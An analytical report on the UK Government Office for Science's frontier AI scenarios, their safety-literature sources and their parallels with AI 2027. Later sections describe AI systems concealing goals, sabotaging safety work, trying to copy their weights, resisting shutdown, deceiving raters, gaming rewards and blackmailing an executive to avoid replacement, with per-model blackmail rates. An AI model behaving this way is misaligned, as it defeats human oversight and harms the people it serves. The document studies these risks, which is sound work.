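AI Disrupts the Workforce is perhaps the most useful example because it combines the top safety score with serious harm. The Government Office for Science concluded from it that policymakers need to consider the effects of ordinary, well-intentioned use, as well as controlling AI and preventing misuse. Someone who assumed that safe systems lead to safe outcomes could easily have missed this. Experts might have thought of the same scenario without a grid, but nobody compared the two approaches.

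The method is much weaker at finding new factors, because it can only recombine the ones people put into it, which came from existing research and expert workshops. In both years, for example, GO-Science included an uncertainty about how concentrated the ownership of frontier AI would be, but none about what the companies and governments that owned it would want to do with it.

The filter and the vote may also remove surprises. Ritchey advises analysts to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible, because some turn out to be new ideas. A vote tends to work against this, because a surprising future is more or less one that most experts don't expect. Asking for a diverse set offers some protection, but the voters chose from a list already filtered for plausibility.

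GO-Science partly allowed for this. Alongside the grid, it described ten "wildcards", two for each uncertainty, that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. It recommended using them as shocks to test plans. They included a superintelligence that emerges from repeated self-improvement, a movement to protect AI systems, and a decline in human company as people met their social needs through AI.

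Less than three years later, versions of all three were in the main narratives. In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement and some people argue for AI rights. Even in Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. Somebody had thought of these possibilities in 2023, but they were left out of the main narratives because they were judged unlikely.

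### Gaps in the score tables

No 2023 scenario scores above 3 on cooperation, and only AI Disappoints scores 3. In that scenario, AI is weak and worsening climate change helps to bring countries together. The low scores are surprising because the experts thought that high cooperation went well with controlled access, safe systems and wide use. Five of the six possible pairs among those four outcomes appear in their lists of the most coherent pairings. Few combinations in the grid could have had better support, but the final set doesn't include this one, probably because GO-Science had decided to leave out largely benign futures. Ritchey accepts that analysts may exclude options because of values or purpose if they do so carefully and label it clearly, and GO-Science did state its decision openly.

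The omission weakens one of the first report's main conclusions, though. GO-Science recommended stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" step, because more of it would have made the problems in every scenario easier to manage. That is quite plausible, but the scenarios cannot test it, because none of them shows countries cooperating closely and failing anyway, for instance because they agreed on the wrong standards or could not detect cheating. Augmented Growth, which is rated 5 for cooperation, partly fills this gap, since its countries agree on standards but struggle to confirm that others are complying.

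The 2026 set also has no scenario in which the strongest AI obeys its owners. Take-Off is the only one with top capability, and it has the lowest possible security score because its leading AI system secretly resists control. The 2023 set came closer with Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In that scenario the company appeared to control its system, and GO-Science warned that whoever controlled such a system would have a huge amount of power. In Take-Off, an American public-private partnership holds extreme power but does not really control the system that gives it that power.

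Better alignment would help in Take-Off, but it would not stop a company or government from using a perfectly obedient system to dominate everyone else. The security score makes this risk hard to see because it combines whether systems obey with whether people misuse them. An obedient system controlled by a would-be dictator would score well on obedience and terribly on misuse, and readers would learn very little from an average of the two.

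Two other combinations disappeared between 2023 and 2026:

- **Top capability with open access:** Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 on both. In the new set, full openness occurs only where capability is 1.
- **Strong AI that relatively few people use:** The same 2023 scenario scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. In 2026 every scenario with capability of 3 or more has adoption of at least 4.

The Government Office for Science acknowledged that its scenarios generally assume that better systems lead to more adoption, and that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could break this link. Twenty scenarios would be unusable in a workshop, but any set of five will leave out most possible futures. A department that relies on these five as a shared baseline should check whether they include the future that worries it most.

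### The policy-off rule

Because both sets of scenarios are policy-off, officials can test any policy against the same starting point, for example by asking what a licensing scheme for AI developers would change. GO-Science also doesn't have to guess which policies ministers will adopt.

The scenarios assume no new UK policy, which makes them less realistic, but the same rule would do more harm to a set of American scenarios. GO-Science pointed out in 2023 that many of the factors in the scenarios are global and that UK policymakers can influence them only partly. An American scenario with no new American policy would be much harder to believe, because decisions in Washington directly affect the leading developers and their supply of chips. The British rule leaves other governments free to act, and in the Take-Off scenario the US government does so on a large scale.

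Still, governments respond to events, and their responses affect how a crisis develops. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, populist parties campaign against AI, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics. GO-Science nevertheless assumed that regulation, large-scale redistribution and public backlash would not stop the change. A British government that did nothing new in those circumstances would probably not last long, so the rule that government does nothing new is least believable in the scenarios where the harm is greatest.

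Every scenario leaves out new British intervention, which also limits what anyone can conclude from the set. One of the key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm without government intervention, but the scenarios cannot show that intervention would have prevented the harm. They also cannot show a new policy backfiring, such as a hasty ban driving developers abroad. And they cannot show the British government becoming a source of danger itself, for example by starting to use AI for mass surveillance.

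GO-Science did not apply the rule entirely consistently. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems, so the UK has presumably agreed to them. An official considering whether the UK should push for such standards will find them already in place in this scenario.

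The rule may also have affected public reactions. In the engagement exercise on the first set, 32 people discussed the scenarios over two workshops. Although facilitators reminded them that the scenarios were gloomy by design, participants still found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, and they preferred AI Disappoints, in which society and jobs stay much the same. The Government Office for Science thought the design had probably influenced participants. The design can't fully explain their reactions, though, because they had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario.

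### No probabilities

Besides deep uncertainty, there is a practical reason to leave out probabilities. If officials learn that one scenario has a 60% chance, they may plan for that one and ignore the rest, which defeats the purpose of having a set. The scenarios also overlap. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several, or to move from one into another, so it isn't clear what a 30% probability for Slow Burn would mean.

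On the other hand, departments have limited budgets and must decide which dangers to prepare for. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in a world like Take-Off. On average, it is worth buying only if the chance of such a world is above 1%. The scenarios don't help officials make this choice. Without guidance, some readers will probably treat all five as equally likely, which is itself a poor probability judgement.

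GO-Science could have avoided some of this by asking experts for probabilities of simpler events. It grouped the 2026 scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. Those three paths overlap far less than the scenarios do, and experts could have given a range of estimates for each without judging every detail of a narrative. Instead, GO-Science suggested that policy teams work out for themselves what to measure to tell which future was approaching.

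## Where did the risks in the 2023 UK report come from?

The scenarios show how several dangers might combine. In *Future risks of frontier AI*, the UK Government paper that included short versions of the scenarios, GO-Science also listed the dangers separately: eight categories of future risk, three pathways to catastrophe, and five capabilities that would make a catastrophe more likely. The sources of these lists are easier to trace than those of the scenarios, because GO-Science gave references for the pathways and named its outside advisers.

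### The three lists

GO-Science based the eight categories on "the risks evident today" and cited no source for them, but they fit a scheme that AI governance researchers were already using. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarised that scheme, which covers misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose; accidents, which come from faults and oversights; and structural risks, which come from the way a system changes the world around it, even if nobody misuses it and nothing breaks.

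| Kind of risk | Categories in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Misuse | New capabilities for malicious actors |
| Accident | Misapplication by people who mean no harm; poor performance in ordinary use, such as biased decisions; unintended outcomes when AI systems interact; an autonomous model that escapes human control and does harm |
| Structural | Effects on society, politics and the economy; overreliance that people cannot undo; public concern that reduces the benefits of AI |

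The pathways are more specific:

- **Misalignment:** A highly independent, self-improving system pursues the goal people gave it in a way that harms them, and it avoids correction or shutdown.
- **Single point of failure:** Intense competition leaves one company ahead, and its model comes to control several key systems, directly or as the basis for other models. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways.
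- **Overreliance:** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they don't fully understand. When it fails, they cannot control the consequences.

The five capabilities are autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or oversight (for instance, by a system copying itself to other computers), cooperation with other highly capable AI systems, situational awareness, and self-improvement. GO-Science wrote that experts had pointed these out, but again gave no references.

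A likely source is *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness and the ability to spread to other computers, which roughly match four of the five on GO-Science's list. Several of the others, including deception, persuasion and hacking, are missing from GO-Science's list. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk co-wrote the paper and also advised GO-Science, which may have got the ideas from them in conversation.

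### The works behind the pathways

From about note 80 to note 119, the footnote numbers in the report's main text are one too high, both on the web page and in the original PDF, so they lead readers to the wrong works. For example, the note for a sentence about shutting down AI leads to a paper on machine translation. The White House's agreement with AI companies is cited as note 85 in one passage and, correctly, as note 84 in another.

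With the numbers corrected, the pathways have three sources. The first, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and is written for a general audience. The second is a conference paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, which Bucknall wrote as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. The third is *Paths to failure*, which von Wendt and colleagues (2023) posted on the LessWrong forum. It gives interim results from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on AI safety, and describes its map of the dangers as "preliminary and very likely incomplete".

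All three works come from the safety community or its edges. GO-Science didn't hide this, and introduced the pathways as ones that others had proposed. The closest matches are:

| Pathway | Hendrycks and colleagues | Von Wendt and colleagues | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A rogue AI pursues a flawed goal and resists deactivation | An AI grasps its own place in its plans, then seeks power and improves itself | Not their focus, though they warn that an arms race could make developers careless |
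| Single point of failure | Companies in a race neglect safety | One company or state gains a decisive advantage | Technology companies gain power over governments |
| Overreliance | People slide gradually into dependence | People depend more and more on technology they understand less and less | No close match |

The closest match to GO-Science's misalignment pathway is Hendrycks and colleagues' description of "proxy gaming". People often can't specify exactly what they want, so they give a system a measurable substitute, and the system finds a loophole. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. The agent kept circling the same three targets instead of finishing the race. It crashed and caught fire, but scored more points than it would have by racing normally. A far more powerful system might exploit a flawed goal without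 regard for human life. GO-Science's pathway has the same structure, since its system pursues the goal "it is set". Hendrycks and colleagues also discussed "goal drift", in which a system's goals change later, but GO-Science's pathway doesn't mention it.

Von Wendt and colleagues went much further, arguing that the only stable arrangement of AI and people is one in which a single misaligned AI dominates the future. They reasoned that AI systems would improve at different speeds, and that the fastest would have nothing to gain from cooperating with the rest. On that view, overreliance and a dominant company are only stages on the way to misalignment. GO-Science left the hypothesis out and presented the three pathways as alternatives. This seems sensible, because the argument assumes that an AI system's intelligence can grow more or less without limit, and its main historical evidence is what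 humans did to other species.

GO-Science also changed the ending of the "single point of failure" pathway. In *Paths to failure*, the company that gets ahead effectively rules the world, then either makes its own values permanent or gradually loses control to its AI. In the official version, the company's systems break down instead, which removes the danger that the AI works perfectly and the company abuses it. Shared breakdowns were already a familiar idea in mainstream computer science. In 2021, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, who introduced the term "foundation model", warned that every product built on such a model inherits its defects. GO-Science made a similar point elsewhere in its paper, about undetected bias spreading from a few closed models. The pathway therefore combines two existing ideas, a race from safety writing and a failure from ordinary engineering.

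Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper fits the pathways least well. They argued that existing AI could raise existential risk indirectly, even if no system were close to AGI. For example, recommendation algorithms might polarise voters, which would make legislators less willing to compromise on laws about pandemics or nuclear weapons. Misinformation might reduce trust in government, so that fewer people accept quarantine or vaccination in a pandemic worse than COVID-19. They did not estimate how likely any of these chains of events was.

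Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument matches two other passages better: the category on society, politics and the economy, and a remark that AI might cause catastrophe indirectly, through a conflict. But they also warned of a permanent, repressive surveillance state. This is an existential catastrophe under the definition they adopted from Toby Ord, but not clearly under GO-Science's.

The largest omission is organisational failure, one of the four main sources of risk in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview. They warned that a developer might leak a dangerous model by accident, fail to stop thieves from copying it, or silence employees who raise concerns. They recommended outside audits, a chief risk officer and much stronger information security. None of GO-Science's eight categories covers how AI companies are run, although the Knife's Edge scenario mentions the danger of a powerful system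 falling into the wrong hands.

Because of this borrowing, the GO-Science paper and the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues are not independent sources on the three pathways, which matters to anyone counting them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025), for example, lists both in its references.

### Shutdown and situational awareness

GO-Science cited two papers from 2016 on measures that would let people switch an AI system off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong considered a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is often, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot therefore earns less outside than it otherwise would, and may learn to stay indoors. A more capable system might learn to prevent the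 interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, already avoids this problem, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to avoid it.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if u is the uncertain value of the action,

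E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

so waiting is never worse, provided that the owner always chooses correctly. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the owner wants, and acting alone may be better if the owner makes many mistakes.

Both results concern simplified agents, and neither paper tested a large language model. GO-Science allowed for this limitation, writing that it was uncertain whether such measures were technically feasible and that experts disagreed.

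The reference for situational awareness comes before the numbering error, so it correctly points to *Taken Out of Context*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues posted in September 2023. They tested whether a model could use information from its training that was not repeated in the prompt. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that replies in German, without any example conversations. They asked each model to act as that chatbot and checked whether it replied in German. Models could do this if the training data described the chatbot in many different ways, and larger models did better.

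The worry is that a model that has read about a safety test might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had described an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. But the experimental evidence was less than two months old when GO-Science cited it, so the officials were following this research closely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, co-authored the paper that reported this evidence.

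### Was the report early on overreliance?

Overreliance is the hardest case, because safety researchers paid much more attention to a similar idea after 2023. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. GO-Science had made irreversible dependence one of its three pathways fifteen months earlier.

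The wording closely follows its sources. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "a gradual slide into dependence" in which people hand over more functions because it is convenient. In their story "Autonomous Economy", companies automate to keep up with competitors until business moves too fast for people to follow. People stop learning skills they no longer need and become so dependent on AI that nobody can realistically reverse the process. *Paths to failure* contains a shorter version of the idea and credits part of it to Paul Christiano.

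*What failure looks like*, a forum post Christiano wrote in March 2019, describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, which is slow, AI becomes very good at improving what people can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, while what they really want gets harder to pursue. In the second, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Society eventually depends on so many of these systems that it could not recover if they failed together, and a war or natural disaster might then trigger that failure. GO-Science's pathway, which also ends in a failure that people cannot control, resembles the second version without the influence-seeking.

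| | Christiano, 2019 | GO-Science, 2023 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people lose control | Systems pursue measurable goals or seek influence | People give more control to more capable systems | Competition replaces people in the economy, culture and government |
| Why they can't recover | Systems resist correction, or too many fail at once | They depend on systems they don't fully understand | Institutions no longer need people, so people have little bargaining power |
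| How it ends | Gradual loss of influence, or sudden collapse | Failures that nobody can control | Permanent loss of influence, even if the technology works |

Kulveit and colleagues described a risk that GO-Science did not. They argued that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The two risks call for different precautions. Keeping hospital staff who can work without AI helps protect against the failure GO-Science described, but it would do little to preserve citizens' political influence.

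GO-Science's definition of existential risk may partly explain the difference. It covered only extinction and collapse, so it excluded a future in which people are comfortable but powerless.

Most people already rely on power grids and payment systems they don't understand, and this usually works because specialists can repair them. Dependence becomes dangerous when the specialists lose that ability too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves operators with little practice, then requires unusual skill from them when it fails. GO-Science may have got part of the idea from this tradition, since its advisers included John McDermid, a professor who works on the safety of autonomous systems. The fear dates back at least to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and depend on a machine that nobody fully understands,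 until it breaks down.

The idea predated 2023, and safety researchers took it seriously. In a 2021 survey, they assigned 18% of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to Christiano's slow version and 16% to a takeover by a single superintelligence. Yet most technical work was on controlling individual systems. A few people, notably Andrew Critch and David Krueger, had written at length about losing control through many interacting systems and institutions. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

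Overreliance was neglected by the test used here. The report drew on existing ideas about it but was early in giving them prominence. Even so, GO-Science gave the pathway only two sentences and did little with it in the short scenarios, where it appears mainly as a question about how to prevent existential risks "if society becomes dependent" on an AGI-like system. The older safety writing is enough to explain Kulveit and colleagues' paper, so there is no need to suppose that the report influenced them.

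### What officials changed

GO-Science was much more cautious than its sources in judging how likely the risks were. Its main finding on existential risk was that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from future frontier AI systems that were misaligned or inadequately controlled. The summary added misuse to these conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, thought failing to stop AI races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

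The official finding that extinction can't be ruled out is a very weak claim, because someone who put the risk at one in a million could agree with it. It may still justify some precautions. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. By that standard, the finding is a good reason to investigate, but a minister couldn't use it to decide how much money to move from other problems.

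GO-Science also said that for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, a system would need to gain control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and then be able to manipulate it while defeating attempts to stop it. Safety researchers had broken the problem down in a similar way and added numbers. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises one such argument, by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied his probabilities for six claims to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He treated this as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true.

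Officials gave no figure of their own, but reported that "many experts" considered the risk very unlikely, with few plausible ways for it to happen. The summary calls the risk "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the probability yardstick printed in the same document. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would be alarming, and is about what Ord estimated for AI over the century. The body of the paper uses the phrase "very low likelihood", which isn't on the yardstick. GO-Science was probably using ordinary language to report other people's opinions, but a reader who knew the yardstick could easily have taken "highly unlikely" to mean 10–20%.

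The press simplified the finding further. GO-Science had reported that many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely", but City AM's *No10* (2023) attributed this judgement to GO-Science's own experts. The article opened with the government's inability to rule out such a threat.

Some additions came from critics of the safety community. GO-Science cited an August 2023 *Scientific American* article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argued that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and fake pornography. The UK Government paper includes their worry about distraction and a concern that nobody can independently test hypothetical capabilities. It leaves out their harsher criticism that much of the research behind the warnings is poor science.

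Elsewhere, though, GO-Science noted that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that AI companies needed to impress investors and attract users. It judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said, publicly and privately. It also warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks would be "inefficient" if it meant neglecting clear near-term ones, and argued that investing in reducing today's harms would probably help to prepare for some of the later ones. Price also wanted governments to deal with both kinds of risk together, but he was writing mainly against people who dismissed the long-term dangers.

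### Who advised GO-Science?

Five of the fifty named contributors came from safety organisations: Avin and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Anton Korinek of GovAI, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. Their backgrounds differed. Korinek, for example, is an economist, while Leahy runs a company that works on alignment.

The large AI companies had many more contributors, with fourteen from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI or IBM. Half of those were from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Six contributors held posts at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Others included three clinicians from Birmingham, a law professor and several specialists in robotics and autonomous systems. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and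 Jack Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern science, brought a perspective closer to the critics'. GO-Science said the paper did not necessarily reflect any contributor's views.

Contributors' employers are only a rough guide to their opinions. Hassabis, his colleague Shane Legg and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton all contributed, and none of them worked for a safety organisation, but all three had signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The references are better evidence of influence, and those for the pathways to catastrophe are almost entirely to writing on AI safety.

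### Did the safety community capture the summit?

Some critics thought the safety community had shaped the whole summit. In September 2023, Laurie Clarke reported in *Politico* that people with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much safety research, had gained influence over Rishi Sunak's AI policy. Just before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. They said it put speculation about remote risks ahead of present harms, such as an algorithm firing a worker or unfairly rejecting a loan, and gave the companies building frontier AI too much say.

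The summit's agenda gives the critics some support. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023) records four discussions of risk on the first day. Three covered misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances in its capabilities and loss of control over it. Only one covered AI's effects on society, including elections, bias and inequality.

Safety researchers also seem to have recognised their own subject in the government's papers. The LessWrong post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”* called the main discussion paper "a pretty good primer on AI risk", although the person who posted it had not yet read it all. But the same post quotes the government calling catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and a department captured by safety researchers would probably not have described it that way.

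The usual reply is that the advisers held a mix of views, which was true for both papers. The discussion paper's eight reviewers ranged from Christiano and Bengio to the more sceptical Narayanan, and included Irene Solaiman, who worked on AI policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Only McDermid advised on both papers. Bias, economic disruption and ordinary errors also feature prominently in GO-Science's eight categories.

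This answers the charge that the safety community dictated the text, but not the complaint about the agenda. The government had already decided to focus on frontier AI, so a sociologist on the panel could object to a sentence about extinction but could not easily change the paper's subject. GO-Science left a detailed account of present harms to other reports. The discussion paper also excluded powerful but narrow systems, which ruled out much of the software that worried the letter's signatories, such as programs that score loan applicants.

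The scope suited both the companies and the safety community, since both wanted governments to take the most advanced models seriously, so it is hard to say which had more influence. Ministers also had their own reasons, including the chance to lead on a subject that no other government had claimed. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told reporters that Britain was the first country to formally summarise these risks, according to City AM.

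## How much of the 2026 Take-Off scenario was already in safety writing?

By June 2026, safety researchers had published several detailed accounts of how people might lose control of an advanced AI system. Take-Off, the most extreme of the five scenarios GO-Science published that month, deals with the same danger. If officials had developed their own view of it since 2023, that view should appear in Take-Off.

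### What happens in Take-Off

The scenario begins when companies automate AI research. Each generation of systems helps build the next, so progress accelerates, and scientists make decades' worth of discoveries within a few years. Companies spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record their screens while doing the few tasks that AI still does poorly.

During training, the leading AI system develops unintended goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and it hides them well. It sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. Whenever something goes wrong, the incident looks isolated and the fix seems to work. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy its weights (its trained parameters) to an outside server. The people in charge dismiss such concerns because China is close behind, and they have already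 given the AI control of critical systems.

Staff still sign off on major decisions, but most can no longer contribute much. They almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the system more freedom to pursue its own goals. The economy is growing as fast as it did in the post-war boom, so stopping would be very expensive. The main narrative ends in 2030, before any catastrophe.

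### How two scenarios became one

Take-Off merged two 2023 scenarios: Knife's Edge, which had scored 4 for safety, and Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had scored 1. The Government Office for Science gave Take-Off a 1, which it thought reflected the themes more accurately. It explained that both older scenarios had covered misalignment, but Take-Off defined the risk more clearly.

Readers of Take-Off know from the summary that the system is misaligned, although the people in the story don't. The drawback of this clarity is that an official who reads it will probably conclude that somebody should have switched the system off. Officials dealing with a real system would have good test results, a few worrying signs and a strong economic case for carrying on. That is closer to Knife's Edge, where the evaluators had only suspicions and readers could not tell whether the system was safe.

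Unpredictable Advanced AI seems to have contributed less to the plot of Take-Off. Its autonomous agents come from open-source developers, whereas a single American partnership controls the leading system in Take-Off. The 2026 scenarios do include rogue agents that gather resources and evade shutdown, but these appear in Open Frontier, where AI is much weaker.

### The plot in earlier safety writing

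The central plot goes back at least to July 2022, when Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagined a company that trains one model on many tasks and rewards it when human raters like the results. Raters make mistakes, so the model gets the most reward by being honest when they can check its work and deceiving them when they can't. The company is in a race and sees mostly good behaviour, so it puts many copies to work on research that soon moves too fast for people to follow. By then the copies could achieve more of their goals by taking control than by continuing to obey.

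A month later Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made a similar argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which GO-Science cites. They argued that training could give a system goals that carry over to new situations. Such a system would have reason to seek power, which helps with almost any goal, and to behave well while people were watching.

Joe Carlsmith had already explained that developers might deploy dangerous systems because the systems would be very useful, competitors would be close, and deception could hide the problem until it was too late. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he estimated that if ordinary training methods produced a model that pursued goals and understood its own situation, there was about a 25% chance it would be faking good behaviour to gain power later.

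These texts contain little about governments. Much of the scenario's politics had already appeared in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that automated research would cause an explosion in AI capability, that Washington would draw the leading companies into a joint national project, and that China would make an all-out effort to catch up. He also helped popularise the phrase "drop-in remote worker", which Take-Off puts in quotation marks without citing a source.

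### Comparison with AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) combined most of these elements. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models from Agent-1 to Agent-5. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

| Element | Earlier accounts | *AI 2027* | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Cotra: copies of one model take over research | Agent-4 makes algorithms improve about 50 times faster by September 2027 | AI improves itself rapidly and outperforms experts from 2029 |
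| Concealed goals | Ngo and colleagues: goals from training carry over to new situations | Agent-4 cares about succeeding at tasks and gaining influence, and treats its rules as obstacles | The leading system wants to resist control and gain influence |
| Opaque reasoning | Cotra: people can't follow the work well enough to check it | Models reason in long lists of numbers instead of English | Nobody can verify the system's reasoning |
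| Ignored warnings | Carlsmith: competition pushes developers to deploy | A memo leaks; in one ending a committee votes 6–4 to carry on | A memo leaks; leaders dismiss concerns because of the race |
| State and companies | Aschenbrenner: a joint national project | A joint oversight committee; in one ending the leading companies also merge | The leading companies merge into a public-private partnership |
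| China | Aschenbrenner: an all-out effort to catch up | Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in 2026 and is two months behind in 2027 | Beijing has fully nationalised the sector and is close behind |
| Ending | Cotra: AI systems take over | AI kills almost everyone, or a small committee stays in control | None |

Every element in the table had appeared in safety writing before 2026, so the plot of Take-Off counts as restated by the test used here. Take-Off differs from the earlier writing mainly in how much it explains.

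The opaque reasoning in Take-Off had already appeared in *AI 2027*. The models of 2025 mostly reasoned by writing text, and each word or part of a word carried about 17 bits of information. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets its models pass on long lists of numbers instead, which might carry more than a thousand times as much. The models think better, but people can no longer read their reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that companies might not adopt this technique, which would make misalignment much easier to notice. GO-Science gave no cause for the opacity in Take-Off, so an official can't use the scenario to test a rule that AI systems must reason in plain language.

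Some of the wording is also close. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare. In Take-Off, even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless" through cyberwarfare. In both stories, companies pay people to record themselves at work, and both compare the tension with the Cold War. The leading AI in each resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) but would be dangerous if terrorists obtained the model itself.

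*AI 2027* is not in GO-Science's reference list, none of its authors appears in the acknowledgements, and the drafters did not say whether they had used it. They had probably read it, or something based on it. Both teams could have taken the plot from the same earlier texts, and many people who write about arms races mention the Cold War, but shared sources are a less convincing explanation for the matching phrases and small details. The Centre for Future Generations was more open about its own scenarios and named *AI 2027* among the projects it had contacted for informal feedback. A similar note from GO-Science would have helped readers, who might otherwise treat Take-Off as independent support for the earlier story.

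Take-Off is closer to the older literature in that its leaked memo suggests an attempted escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately left one out, reasoning that a trusted AI system can gain more by staying where it is, since people might notice an escape. Their Agent-4 instead plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. Researchers become suspicious partly because its safety work improves when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been trying to do the work badly. Someone watching only for escapes would miss this kind of sabotage.

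The Take-Off narrative is also more diplomatic than *AI 2027*, in which Chinese spies steal Agent-2 and leaders in Beijing discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. It mentions "persistent concerns" about illicit attempts to obtain AI technology, without naming a culprit, and tension in "strategically sensitive areas". It never names Taiwan, although GO-Science's evidence annex notes that the island makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. This vagueness is understandable from a government, but it makes the scenario less useful to anyone planning for a blockade.

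The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later changed its picture of the American side. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The merger in Take-Off removes this competition, along with the question of what several American systems with different hidden goals might do to one another.

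### The evidence officials cited

The evidence annex relies on experiments with real models as well as theory. In a 2025 study it cites, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research. In another, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told models to beat a stronger chess program, and some tampered with the game instead of playing it.

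The annex also says that current AI systems can blackmail users to prevent a shutdown. Its source is Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave each of 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers never told the model to blackmail anyone, but in the main version they had told it to promote American interests, a goal the company was about to abandon.

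| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article on the study, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, put the highest figure in the headline. The range across models is just as informative, because it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the model. A small addition to the prompt also raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%. In other versions, either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour, but no model misbehaved when both were absent.

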